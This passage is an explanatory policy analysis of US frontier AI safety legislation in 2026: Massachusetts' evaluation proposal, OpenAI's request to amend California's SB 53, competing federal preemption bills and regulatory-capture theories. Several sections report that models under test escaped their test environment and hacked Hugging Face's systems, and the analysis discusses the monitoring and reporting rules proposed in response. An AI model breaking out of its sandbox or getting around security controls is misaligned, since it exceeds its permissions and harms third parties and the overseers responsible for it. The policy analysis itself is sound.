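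The amendment also lets developers choose and pay their evaluators. It bans payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose their other work for the company, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Pooled funding would reduce that incentive. The amendment requires the attorney general to provide or arrange money for evaluators, subject to the state's budget.

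### Where the Massachusetts bill stood in September

The House had passed its own economic development bill, so negotiators from both chambers had to agree on one text. Encode and the Secure AI Project supported the Senate's AI provisions. Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, told The Information that the two groups had written to the negotiators. *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) reports that new rules allow Massachusetts legislators to vote on negotiated bills after the old 31 July deadline.

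Massachusetts still had no broad AI regulation on 16 September, according to WAMC's *Mass. officials, pollster weigh how AI regulations will shape midterms* (2026). The provisions could still become law that autumn. But they took up a few pages of a bill about housing, grants and borrowing, so negotiators could trade them for something unrelated.

Governor Maura Healey had not included AI safeguards in her version of the package. NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (2026) reports that she called for federal regulation in mid-September, but leaves unclear whether she would accept a state law in the meantime. She also wants AI companies to come to Massachusetts, and the Senate's 16 July text included $75 million in grants for developing and using AI. State Senator Paul Mark told WAMC that legislators did not want their rules to become a "red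 flag" that discouraged investment and research. According to Chris Lehane, a similar worry helped OpenAI influence the governors of California and New York.

If Massachusetts drops the evaluations but keeps the yearly audit, it will be a fairly clear case of an existing law limiting a new one. OpenAI and Google publicly opposed the stricter provision, and OpenAI named the law it wanted instead. For the changes to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the public record rarely includes both a developer's opposition and the alternative it wanted.

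### OpenAI's request to change SB 53

The day after Fowler's comments appeared, OpenAI asked California for stricter rules. In July, models OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar breakouts. Politico found that SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the hack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

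OpenAI's global affairs team published its request on LinkedIn. Willing quotes the two changes it wanted:

- Developers should have to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get around a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.
- The law should require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, specifically to stop models from circumventing a company's internal controls.

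The first change would cover a model that breaks into another company's systems to read private files, as in the Hugging Face case. It would not cover a model that deletes a hospital's records without reading them, or a thief who copies a model's weights. The second change is broader, but OpenAI did not say what the stronger protections should be.

OpenAI also asked for monitoring, but its wording doesn't require developers to report what they find. The Legislature might well have added a reporting duty, since SB 53 already has a system for incident reports. But disclosure was the main gap the July hack had exposed. OpenAI revealed the incident voluntarily, and on 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

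The July 2025 text of SB 53 might have covered the hack, because it would have required reports of some losses of control even if nobody was injured. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

The Next Web describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to SB 53. That is true of the period since the law took effect, but Anthropic had already said when it endorsed the bill that it wanted the rules to go further.

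### What California did in September

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico doubted that legislators could act in time. Newsom had until 30 September to sign bills. *California governor Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Business Standard, covers new laws on job losses and workplace surveillance that he signed that day but mentions no amendment to SB 53.

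Newsom did sign a law in September that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and undergo an independent audit, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. SB 53 still doesn't require an independent audit for catastrophic risks.

Newsom also ordered the state to consult experts on improving its oversight of AI companies. He said California had "to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership" and did not rule out calling legislators back for a special session. A special session could give OpenAI's proposal another chance before he leaves office in January.

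### Why OpenAI asked for a stricter law

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was responding to new evidence. It had just learned that a model can cause harm before release, and the first change it requested closely matches what its models had done. The company wrote that harmonization "does not mean freezing safety requirements in place" and that common rules should incorporate lessons from real events. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the specific request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps to have OpenAI say so.

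Calvin was less impressed by the rest of the post. He found OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company had behaved at the time. OpenAI called its plan for states to pass matching laws "reverse federalism", but Calvin said it "seems kinda like normal federalism".

Another possible explanation is reputation. A company whose models have just hacked someone has an obvious reason to look responsible, and a request made days before a legislative session ends is unlikely to become law soon. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that OpenAI could present its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. A Google DeepMind employee he interviewed was less cynical and called the breakouts a wake-up call to make training environments more secure.

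Miles Brundage, who had criticized OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom, made a wider complaint in the Guardian: "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails." He noted that some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried less than a year earlier to overturn most state AI laws. Their record is a good reason to doubt their motives, but it doesn't make the proposed change to SB 53 a bad one. OpenAI could have eased some of the doubt by promising to monitor its models in training even if California did not require it, but The Next Web reports that the company had not said whether it would.

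The third explanation, that OpenAI would rather improve the common template than face a different one, best accounts for its behavior in the two states. In the same week, it opposed a Massachusetts proposal for outsiders to evaluate models regularly and publish their findings, and it proposed a narrower duty in California for developers to monitor their own models. Other states might copy the California rule.

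OpenAI's request to California is hard to reconcile with Fowler's warning. If California had adopted the change, SB 53 would have differed from the laws in New York and Illinois until those states made the same change. So OpenAI can accept some inconsistency between states when it thinks the new rule is good, and its real disagreement with Anthropic is over how much power to give outside evaluators.

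These explanations are compatible, and the hack probably prompted the request even if OpenAI also had other motives. OpenAI's conduct when legislatures reconvene in 2027 should make its motives clearer. If it wants the change mainly for safety, it has good reason to ask New York and Illinois for the same rule and to press California again, when legislators will have a full session to consider it.

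## Proposals to turn state laws into one federal law

New York and Illinois could go further than SB 53 because one state's law doesn't bind another, but a federal law can bind every state. If Congress sets a minimum, or "floor", states may still require more of developers. If it sets a maximum, or "ceiling", a state that wants stricter rules has to persuade Congress to change the law, even when the federal rules have fallen behind the technology.

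In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and two members of the House each proposed writing frontier safety duties into federal law and displacing state laws in return. They differed over how strong the federal duties should be and how much power the states should give up.

### Preemption without a federal standard

Earlier attempts would have overridden state laws without replacing them with federal safety duties. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one of these, a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

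President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with AI laws the administration considered "onerous", but it did not itself repeal any state laws. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

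Federal pressure can still change or stop state AI laws without a court ruling. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a frontier AI bill that would have required public safety plans and incident reports. The White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

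### What the three proposals contain

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026. It asked Congress to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois and to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, a formal role. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same risks.

Anthropic released its Advanced AI Framework the same month. On 16 October Politico reported that the company had been showing lawmakers a draft bill based on the framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

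Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It grew out of a much larger discussion draft of 4 June, which would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

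OpenAI's terms in the table come from its blueprint. The FRONTIER Act's terms come from the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and, for emergency orders and preemption, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The terms of Anthropic's draft come from press reports, the company's description and comments from people who read the text.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
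|---|---|---|---|
| Duties taken from state laws | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protections, yearly audits | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protections | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, yearly audits |
| Duties added | CAISI tests the most capable models before release; certified outsiders assess developers periodically | Registered outsiders evaluate developers and their models periodically; developers report models that break out and get into other systems | Licensed outsiders assess the very largest developers at least every six months; developers report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt |
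| Power to make new rules | CAISI sets standards for evaluations and assessors | Almost none | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for assessors |
| Power to stop a model | None for CAISI | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Commerce, by temporary order, which the developer can challenge |
| State laws displaced | Laws on "the same frontier safety risks" | Rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting | "New substantive obligations" on developers in the same three areas |
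| State laws kept | Laws on other subjects, such as youth protection, energy and AI education | Child protection, whistleblower laws, liability under common law | General laws, rules for businesses and people that use AI, protection of minors, the state's own purchasing |

OpenAI's blueprint has the broadest preemption because it defines the state laws it would displace by the risks they address. It could therefore displace a state law that protects employees who report catastrophic risks, although OpenAI wants federal whistleblower protections to replace it. The FRONTIER Act displaces three kinds of duty, and whistleblower protection isn't one of them, so California's protections would probably remain in force.

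### OpenAI's tests without a veto

OpenAI offered the White House only voluntary access in March 2025, but its June 2026 blueprint would make testing compulsory for the most capable models once CAISI has the staff and expertise. The blueprint also goes further than SB 53 in some respects. Developers would have to protect the weights of unreleased models and report unauthorized access to sensitive weights even if no one was injured.

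But CAISI could only recommend changes. If it found that a model gave usable instructions for making a nerve agent, the developer would have to publish the finding and its own response, but could still release the model. If CAISI missed the legal deadline for finishing a test, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore weaken the main new safeguard by underfunding CAISI, without repealing the safeguard itself.

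OpenAI limited the incident duty to incidents "involving deployed models", so it would not have covered July's Hugging Face hack, which came from models still in testing.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that marked up the blueprint, objected that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on test methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. It thought OpenAI had given single sentences to institutions that would take years to build. This delay is a serious problem because OpenAI wants Congress to displace state laws "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which could mean when the bill passes or when the federal system works. If it means when the bill passes, Illinois could lose its audits years before anyone is ready to replace them.

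### How the FRONTIER Act goes beyond state law

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would have to review them at least once a year. A company could no longer comply by publishing a vague document, as it can under SB 53.

The act would also require every "large" developer to have a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its own framework. "Very large" developers would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a body licensed by Commerce, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem. This would give the IVO a reason not to be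 lenient with the company that pays it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill leaves the decision to release a risky model with the company, which has a strong incentive to release it. An IVO would review the company's reasoning, but the government could halt a model only when catastrophe is imminent. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

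A developer counts as large if, over three years, it has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. This would include some well-funded companies that fall below SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. A company with no revenue would still be exempt from the framework and audit requirements, however much it spent.

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds, and the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, but could not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the act to them. Judging by the summary's wording, states probably couldn't fill the gap, because the preemption clause protects "AI developers" generally, not just those with federal duties.

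The sponsors evidently meant that clause to displace existing state laws as well as new ones, since Trahan's office explained that it is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The word "new" fits that aim awkwardly, because "new substantive obligations," read alone, might spare laws that states have already passed.

States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

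### Could Massachusetts keep frequent evaluations?

The Massachusetts Senate's proposal would have outsiders evaluate large developers' models at least every 120 days and publish their findings. If the state enacted it, whether the requirement survived would depend on which federal proposal Congress chose.

OpenAI's blueprint would remove the duty in Massachusetts because it concerns frontier safety risks. Developers would instead undergo testing by CAISI before release and periodic outside assessments. OpenAI did not specify how often the assessments should take place. It wanted the findings to go to CAISI but did not ask for them to be published.

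The FRONTIER Act as introduced would displace the duty as well, since independent verification is one of the three areas it reserves for federal law. Very large developers would undergo an assessment at least every six months instead of every 120 days. A developer earning $1 billion a year would have only the yearly audit, because the act's "very large" test requires revenue above $5 billion over three years. The act preserves state procurement rules, so Massachusetts could perhaps refuse to buy models whose developers don't accept frequent evaluations.

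Anthropic's draft bill would reportedly also override the third-party audit duty, even though the company had backed the Massachusetts proposal. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists third-party audits among the subjects on which federal law would replace state and local rules.

### The reaction to Anthropic's draft

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opposed the draft and collected reactions to it. Nathan Calvin of Encode was angriest about two provisions that he thought worked badly together. One appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model, even to protect their citizens from an imminent catastrophe. The other made it hard for the federal government to suspend a model. The Commerce Department would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and a court would have to weigh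 the harm to the developer and would give the department's judgment no deference. Calvin concluded that the bill would leave people less protected than they are now.

The first provision could have an immediate effect. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop the company from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. If Calvin read the draft correctly, such an order might become impossible to enforce in some cases.

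Charlie Bullock of LawAI was more generous, calling the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and crediting Anthropic with doing more than other frontier developers. He liked that auditors would work continuously and have better access to information than under the FRONTIER Act. But he thought the draft was weaker on emergency shutdowns and on rulemaking, which he called "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's text. In a press release from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, he had called that act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." By October he thought a new bill should go further than the FRONTIER Act, because political support for safety had grown since July.

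Bullock also pointed out that evaluators would only have to register with Commerce, not get a government license. The developers they evaluate could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. He expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic might choose a good evaluator, he wrote, but it had no reason to assume that its competitors would.

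Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a public statement, which thezvi quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft turned the June framework into legislative language at the request of federal policymakers, and that it didn't include everything Anthropic wanted in law. He then answered four criticisms.

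He promised to revise the preemption text to make it clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in "regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model". The first change might let Massachusetts decide who is qualified to evaluate a model, but not necessarily how often evaluations take place. The second doesn't fully answer Calvin, because requiring a company to be able to shut down a model is different from ordering it to do so.

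Cimino wanted courts to be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as they can act on urgent workplace or chemical hazards, with safeguards against abuse. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz answered that a court can issue a temporary order over a workplace hazard without first notifying the employer. He thought the government should be able to halt a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, since some AI disasters might be irreversible.

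The draft would let a court block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Cimino said Anthropic had taken this threshold from California law and agreed that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it. The threshold limits only the power to block a model, and Cimino said the draft leaves companies' liability intact, so Mother Jones overstated the problem when it complained that the government couldn't regulate a model that might kill a few people.

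The FRONTIER Act, which critics preferred, uses the same threshold figures for its emergency orders, so the threshold doesn't explain their preference. The main difference is that it lets Commerce act before a judge has agreed. It also covers chemical and nuclear weapons, whereas press reports of Anthropic's draft mention only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control.

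In his last reply, about the summer's incidents, Cimino said the draft already covered internal use and would require a report when a model breaks out of its test environment and gains access to outside systems. If that is right, Mowshowitz was wrong to suggest that the damage threshold would have exempted an incident like the Hugging Face hack from reporting. Cimino said Anthropic was also studying stricter reporting rules and ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators.

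Rulemaking was not among the four criticisms he listed. Bullock suggested a defense that Cimino didn't make, that a president who disliked a particular AI company could misuse broad powers over it. Anthropic had reason to worry about this. CNA reports that the Trump administration barred it from the Pentagon in February and forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But the risk of misuse is a better argument for letting a judge review shutdowns than for leaving out rulemaking, because the FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to publish proposed rules and take comments before adopting them, which gives a company time to object.

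### Anthropic's federal draft and its state campaign

Anthropic already preferred federal rules when it endorsed SB 53. Supporting stricter state laws is consistent with that preference if each new law raises the standard that Congress must match before it overrides state laws.

The June framework set roughly that condition. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, quoted it as opposing preemption unless Congress enacts a regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". He argued that the October draft did not meet this condition because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws. He cited internal use of models, reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered as examples.

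Cimino's explanation was that some members of Congress have "deep reservations" about passing AI legislation that doesn't also limit regulation. That is a believable reason to put preemption in a draft, but it doesn't explain why the draft had to displace state evaluations without licensing the federal evaluators. Mowshowitz suspected that Anthropic was protecting its business. The draft's court process would help a company that feared another sudden suspension.

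The draft exceeds the strongest state law in some respects. Illinois requires a yearly check on whether a developer keeps its commitments, while Anthropic's text would have outsiders evaluate the models and would explicitly let a court halt one. But by the company's own standard, a few improvements aren't enough to justify preemption. Anthropic's promise to revise the preemption clause suggests the draft went further than the framework was meant to go.

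### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of the three proposals has become law. OpenAI's blueprint remains a set of recommendations, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the bill could join others in a package for a December floor vote.

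The November elections changed the bargaining. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal act does. *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that she also wanted federal officials to be able to order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might proceed without him.

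Under her revision, Massachusetts could probably keep its evaluations, since it would require them every 120 days and the federal act every six months. But somebody would have to decide whether a state law is "more protective". The answer could depend on whether they compared single duties or whole laws, because Massachusetts would require more frequent evaluations, while the federal act would let the government halt a model.

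A floor would also give developers less of what they wanted from preemption. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democratic supporter of the original bill, had praised it for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork". Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued at a debate on 1 December that companies need a consistent national standard, and warned that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA has also estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't show what a developer would save by not having to follow stricter frontier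 safety laws.

Butler, who debated Schruers, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then resolve any direct conflicts between state and federal law. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, was willing to let the federal government address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposed broad preemption. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of a proposed three-year freeze. Keith attributes the freeze to the FRONTIER Act, but it comes from the June discussion draft. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date.

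Trahan had not released the full text of her revision by the end of November. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce either version of the FRONTIER Act. Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that Democrats could then push for stronger safeguards instead of accepting the compromises made in the old Congress. She also expected companies to resist a federal law less if it followed the New York and Illinois laws, because OpenAI and Anthropic had helped shape those laws.

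## Whether requests for alignment entrench rules the firms already meet

Critics who say that developers have entrenched the rules they already met are making an argument with three premises:

- The developers asked for a kind of law that they already complied with.
- Lawmakers moved toward that kind of law because the developers asked.
- The law, once enacted, became harder to exceed.

The argument depends on all three. If lawmakers would have chosen the same law without the requests, the law may still be hard to exceed, but the requests didn't cause that. If other states can easily go further, the developers gained some time at most.

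David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House on AI, made a sweeping version of the charge on 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. In a post on X, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

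Clark called the attack "perplexing". The Decoder reported him as saying that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and held "a slightly different view" in some. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Dario Amodei also rebutted the charge and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

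Clark's reply about Anthropic's relations with the White House doesn't settle whether the state laws favored the company. But Sacks's claim about responsibility is weak. States proposed more than 1,000 AI laws in 2025, according to *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an article by Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Most had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. California and New York legislators had written their frontier bills before Anthropic published its model law in July 2025, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only in the last week of the session. Sacks's suggestion that Anthropic wanted laws that suited it is better supported, since the company itself said its proposal would codify what it already did.

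### What three economic theories predict

"Regulatory capture" usually refers to an idea from the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation, which operates mainly for their benefit. A rule worth millions to a few companies may cost each voter a few cents, so the companies organize and offer politicians votes and money, while few voters find it worthwhile even to learn about the rule. Stigler expected industries to use this advantage to obtain subsidies, fixed prices, restrictions on substitutes and, above all, barriers to new competitors.

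*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the idea to AI. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to the companies that have it, and those companies have interests of their own. This describes SB 53 fairly well, because the act leaves the content of safety frameworks to developers. This process needn't involve corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out in arguing against a central AI regulator.

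Stigler's theory also predicts barriers to entry. SB 53 does little to create them, since it exempts smaller companies from most duties, but such an exemption is compatible with his theory. Stigler wrote that small firms have more influence over a regulated industry than their market share would give them, because politicians also consider their political strength. His example was the US oil import quota system, which gave small refiners generous shares. However, the theory is harder to test if both barriers and exemptions can count in its favor.

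*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, gives a more specific account of why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. The paper considers a dominant firm whose competitors' costs rise. If a new rule makes those competitors charge more or produce less, the firm can sell the same quantity at a higher price. Its profit grows if the price rises by more than its own average cost. The firm can gain this way without driving competitors out of the market or selling at a loss to hurt them.

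A hypothetical rule might cost a developer with $20 billion in revenue $20 million a year, and a competitor with $600 million in revenue $15 million. The larger company would pay more, but only 0.1% of its revenue, compared with 2.5% for its competitor. It still may not gain anything, because the cost of writing a safety framework doesn't rise with each extra customer, so the competitor has little reason to raise its prices. The rule would help the larger company mainly if it led the competitor to leave the market or deterred others from entering.

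On this theory, incumbents should favor broad coverage and duties they already meet. Anthropic's proposals partly fit. Its June 2026 federal framework would cover developers of very large models if their AI revenue exceeds $500 million a year or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Like the company's 2025 proposal, it would therefore reach well-funded competitors with little revenue, although there is also a safety reason to cover them.

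*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, examines an earlier stage, when companies regulate themselves to prevent a law. It models a contest in which campaigning for a law is costly. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to safety advocates and a successful campaign would cost them 4, leaving a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily adopt measures worth 7 to the advocates, the advocates do better by not campaigning, and the companies avoid the strict law. Both sides can be better off, although the public gets weaker protection than the law would have given. In data on toxic chemical releases in the United States, companies cut pollution more when conservation groups gained members, which the economists took as a sign that regulation was more likely.

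Frontier developers published voluntary policies while governments were considering rules, as this model predicts. But advocates kept campaigning, and three states passed laws, possibly because the model's bargain depends on developers keeping up their voluntary policies. If developers weaken those policies until they are worth only 5 to the advocates, a campaign becomes worthwhile again. Several developers did weaken their pledges in 2026.

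In the model, SB 53 could also become entrenched without any lobbying. Once California makes developers publish their frameworks, New Yorkers can read them too. A New York law then adds less than if California had done nothing, so advocates there have less to gain from a costly campaign.

### The $500 million threshold and the investors' reply

In all three states, most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. Both facts weaken the claim that these laws hurt small competitors.

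As California was finishing SB 53, Perault and Ramaswamy argued that compliance would be hardest for what their firm calls "Little Tech". They wrote that large companies employ hundreds of lawyers, while a start-up may not have even one. They cited a study of Europe's privacy law in which profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. They also suggested that assessing catastrophic risks could divert a small developer from fixing more ordinary safety problems.

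This would be a good argument against a law that covered companies of every size, as Europe's privacy law does, but the study is weak evidence about a law with a high revenue threshold. Perault and Ramaswamy also claimed that "every open source AI model developer" would have to comply with the state proposals. That was not true even of New York's original bill, which covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models.

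The investors' better reply is that start-ups can grow past the threshold, which may be what Jeremy Kudon meant when he called it low during the Illinois debate. Venture capitalists hope their start-ups will pass $500 million in revenue, and those that do will face audits and reporting duties while competing with companies many times their size. The threshold only postpones the cost of complying, though by then the company can afford it.

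Perault and Ramaswamy also warned that state laws could protect large local companies from competitors elsewhere. California's SB 53, however, puts its heaviest duties on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which are all based in the state.

People who allege regulatory capture can also have a stake in the outcome. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the tactic of crying "regulatory capture" to oppose regulation. Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz both have investments that might benefit from fewer rules. That is a reason to check their claims, as one would check Anthropic's, but it doesn't refute them.

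### The requests compared

Whether a request looks like an attempt to weaken the law depends on what it is compared with. Critics usually compare it with the bill legislators were considering, while companies compare it with the law already in force. A request can be weaker than the bill but stricter than existing law, so the table gives both comparisons.

In the last column, "strong" means that a dated request, a matching change and the sponsor's acknowledgment are all public. "Moderate" means that the final text closely matches a request or that witnesses from opposing sides agree. "Weak" means that there is little evidence of lobbying beyond timing or motive.

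| Request | Compared with the bill | Compared with the law in force | Result | Evidence that lobbying caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2024: cut SB 1047 back to company protocols and liability | Weaker | Stricter, as California had no such law | Legislators made several of the changes; Newsom vetoed the bill | Strong for the changes, weak for the veto |
| OpenAI, March 2025: federal relief from state laws in return for voluntary access | No bill | Weaker | Congress did not preempt state laws; Trump later ordered lawsuits against them | Weak |
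| Chamber of Commerce coalition, July 2025: lighter duties in SB 53 | Weaker | Stricter | Developers may use system cards; legislators made other cuts | Moderate for reports on new models, weak for the rest |
| OpenAI, August 2025: accept the EU Code or a federal agreement instead of California's rules | Weaker | No new duties for companies that qualify | Not granted, apart from a narrow clause on federal incident rules | Weak |
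| Anthropic, September 2025: pass SB 53 | Same | Stricter | Enacted | Weak |
| Unnamed AI companies, 2025: make the RAISE Act more like SB 53 | Weaker | Stricter in New York, similar to California | Hochul substituted SB 53's text, then made concessions | Moderate |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, May 2026: pass SB 315 with audits | Same | Stricter than any state's law | Enacted | Weak |
| Anthropic, July 2026: require outside evaluators in Massachusetts | Stricter than the first Senate text | Stricter than any state's law | The Senate added them; no final law by mid-September | Weak |
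| OpenAI, August 2026: make Massachusetts follow Illinois | Weaker | Stricter in Massachusetts, similar to Illinois | No final law by mid-September | Too early to judge |
| OpenAI, August 2026: add monitoring duties to SB 53 | No bill | Stricter | No amendment found by the end of September | Nothing to explain |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026: replace state frontier laws with a federal one | Mixed | Mixed | Not enacted | Nothing to explain |

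The claim that companies asked only for rules they already met fits the earlier requests best. None of the listed requests through the end of 2025 would have made a pending bill stricter. The companies mostly wanted frameworks and model reports like the ones they already published. The claim doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic supported some duties in 2026 that went beyond any state's law.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that the Illinois audits only check companies against their own standards. According to Saxena, by September Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was describing disclosure and third-party auditing as common ground between large developers and safety advocates. Anthropic and OpenAI still disagreed about outside evaluators who test the models themselves.

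The evidence that companies' requests changed the laws is uneven. For SB 1047, anyone can compare Anthropic's letter with the amended bill and read the sponsor's explanation. In New York, OpenAI's lobbyist and one of its regular critics both say the company influenced the governor, but what it told her office is not public. The same caution applies to the stricter outcomes. Anthropic's early support for evaluators in Massachusetts doesn't prove that it caused the Senate to add them.

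Public requests may also be a biased sample. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a survey of companies' public positions, reports an impression that they oppose regulation even more in private, though this isn't evidence of any particular conversation. If the impression is correct, the table makes the companies look more favorable to regulation than they are.

### Why the surviving bills cannot show cause

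CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. People often cite this finding first as evidence of regulatory capture, and it is accurate up to June 2026. But several different processes could have produced the same outcome.

A researcher who looked only at enacted laws could not tell whether lobbying had defeated stricter ones. If ten states each considered a strict bill and a light one but enacted only the light one, companies might have defeated every strict bill by lobbying, or they might have stayed silent while the governors vetoed the strict bills because the science seemed too uncertain.

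The real sample is much smaller, and the laws in it are not independent. New York copied California's text and Illinois used its definitions, so the three laws are closer to one decision and two imitations than to three separate decisions. A count of bills also leaves out those never introduced. A legislator who expects a veto or an expensive opposition campaign may drop a provision before any company objects, in which case a study of bills would understate industry influence.

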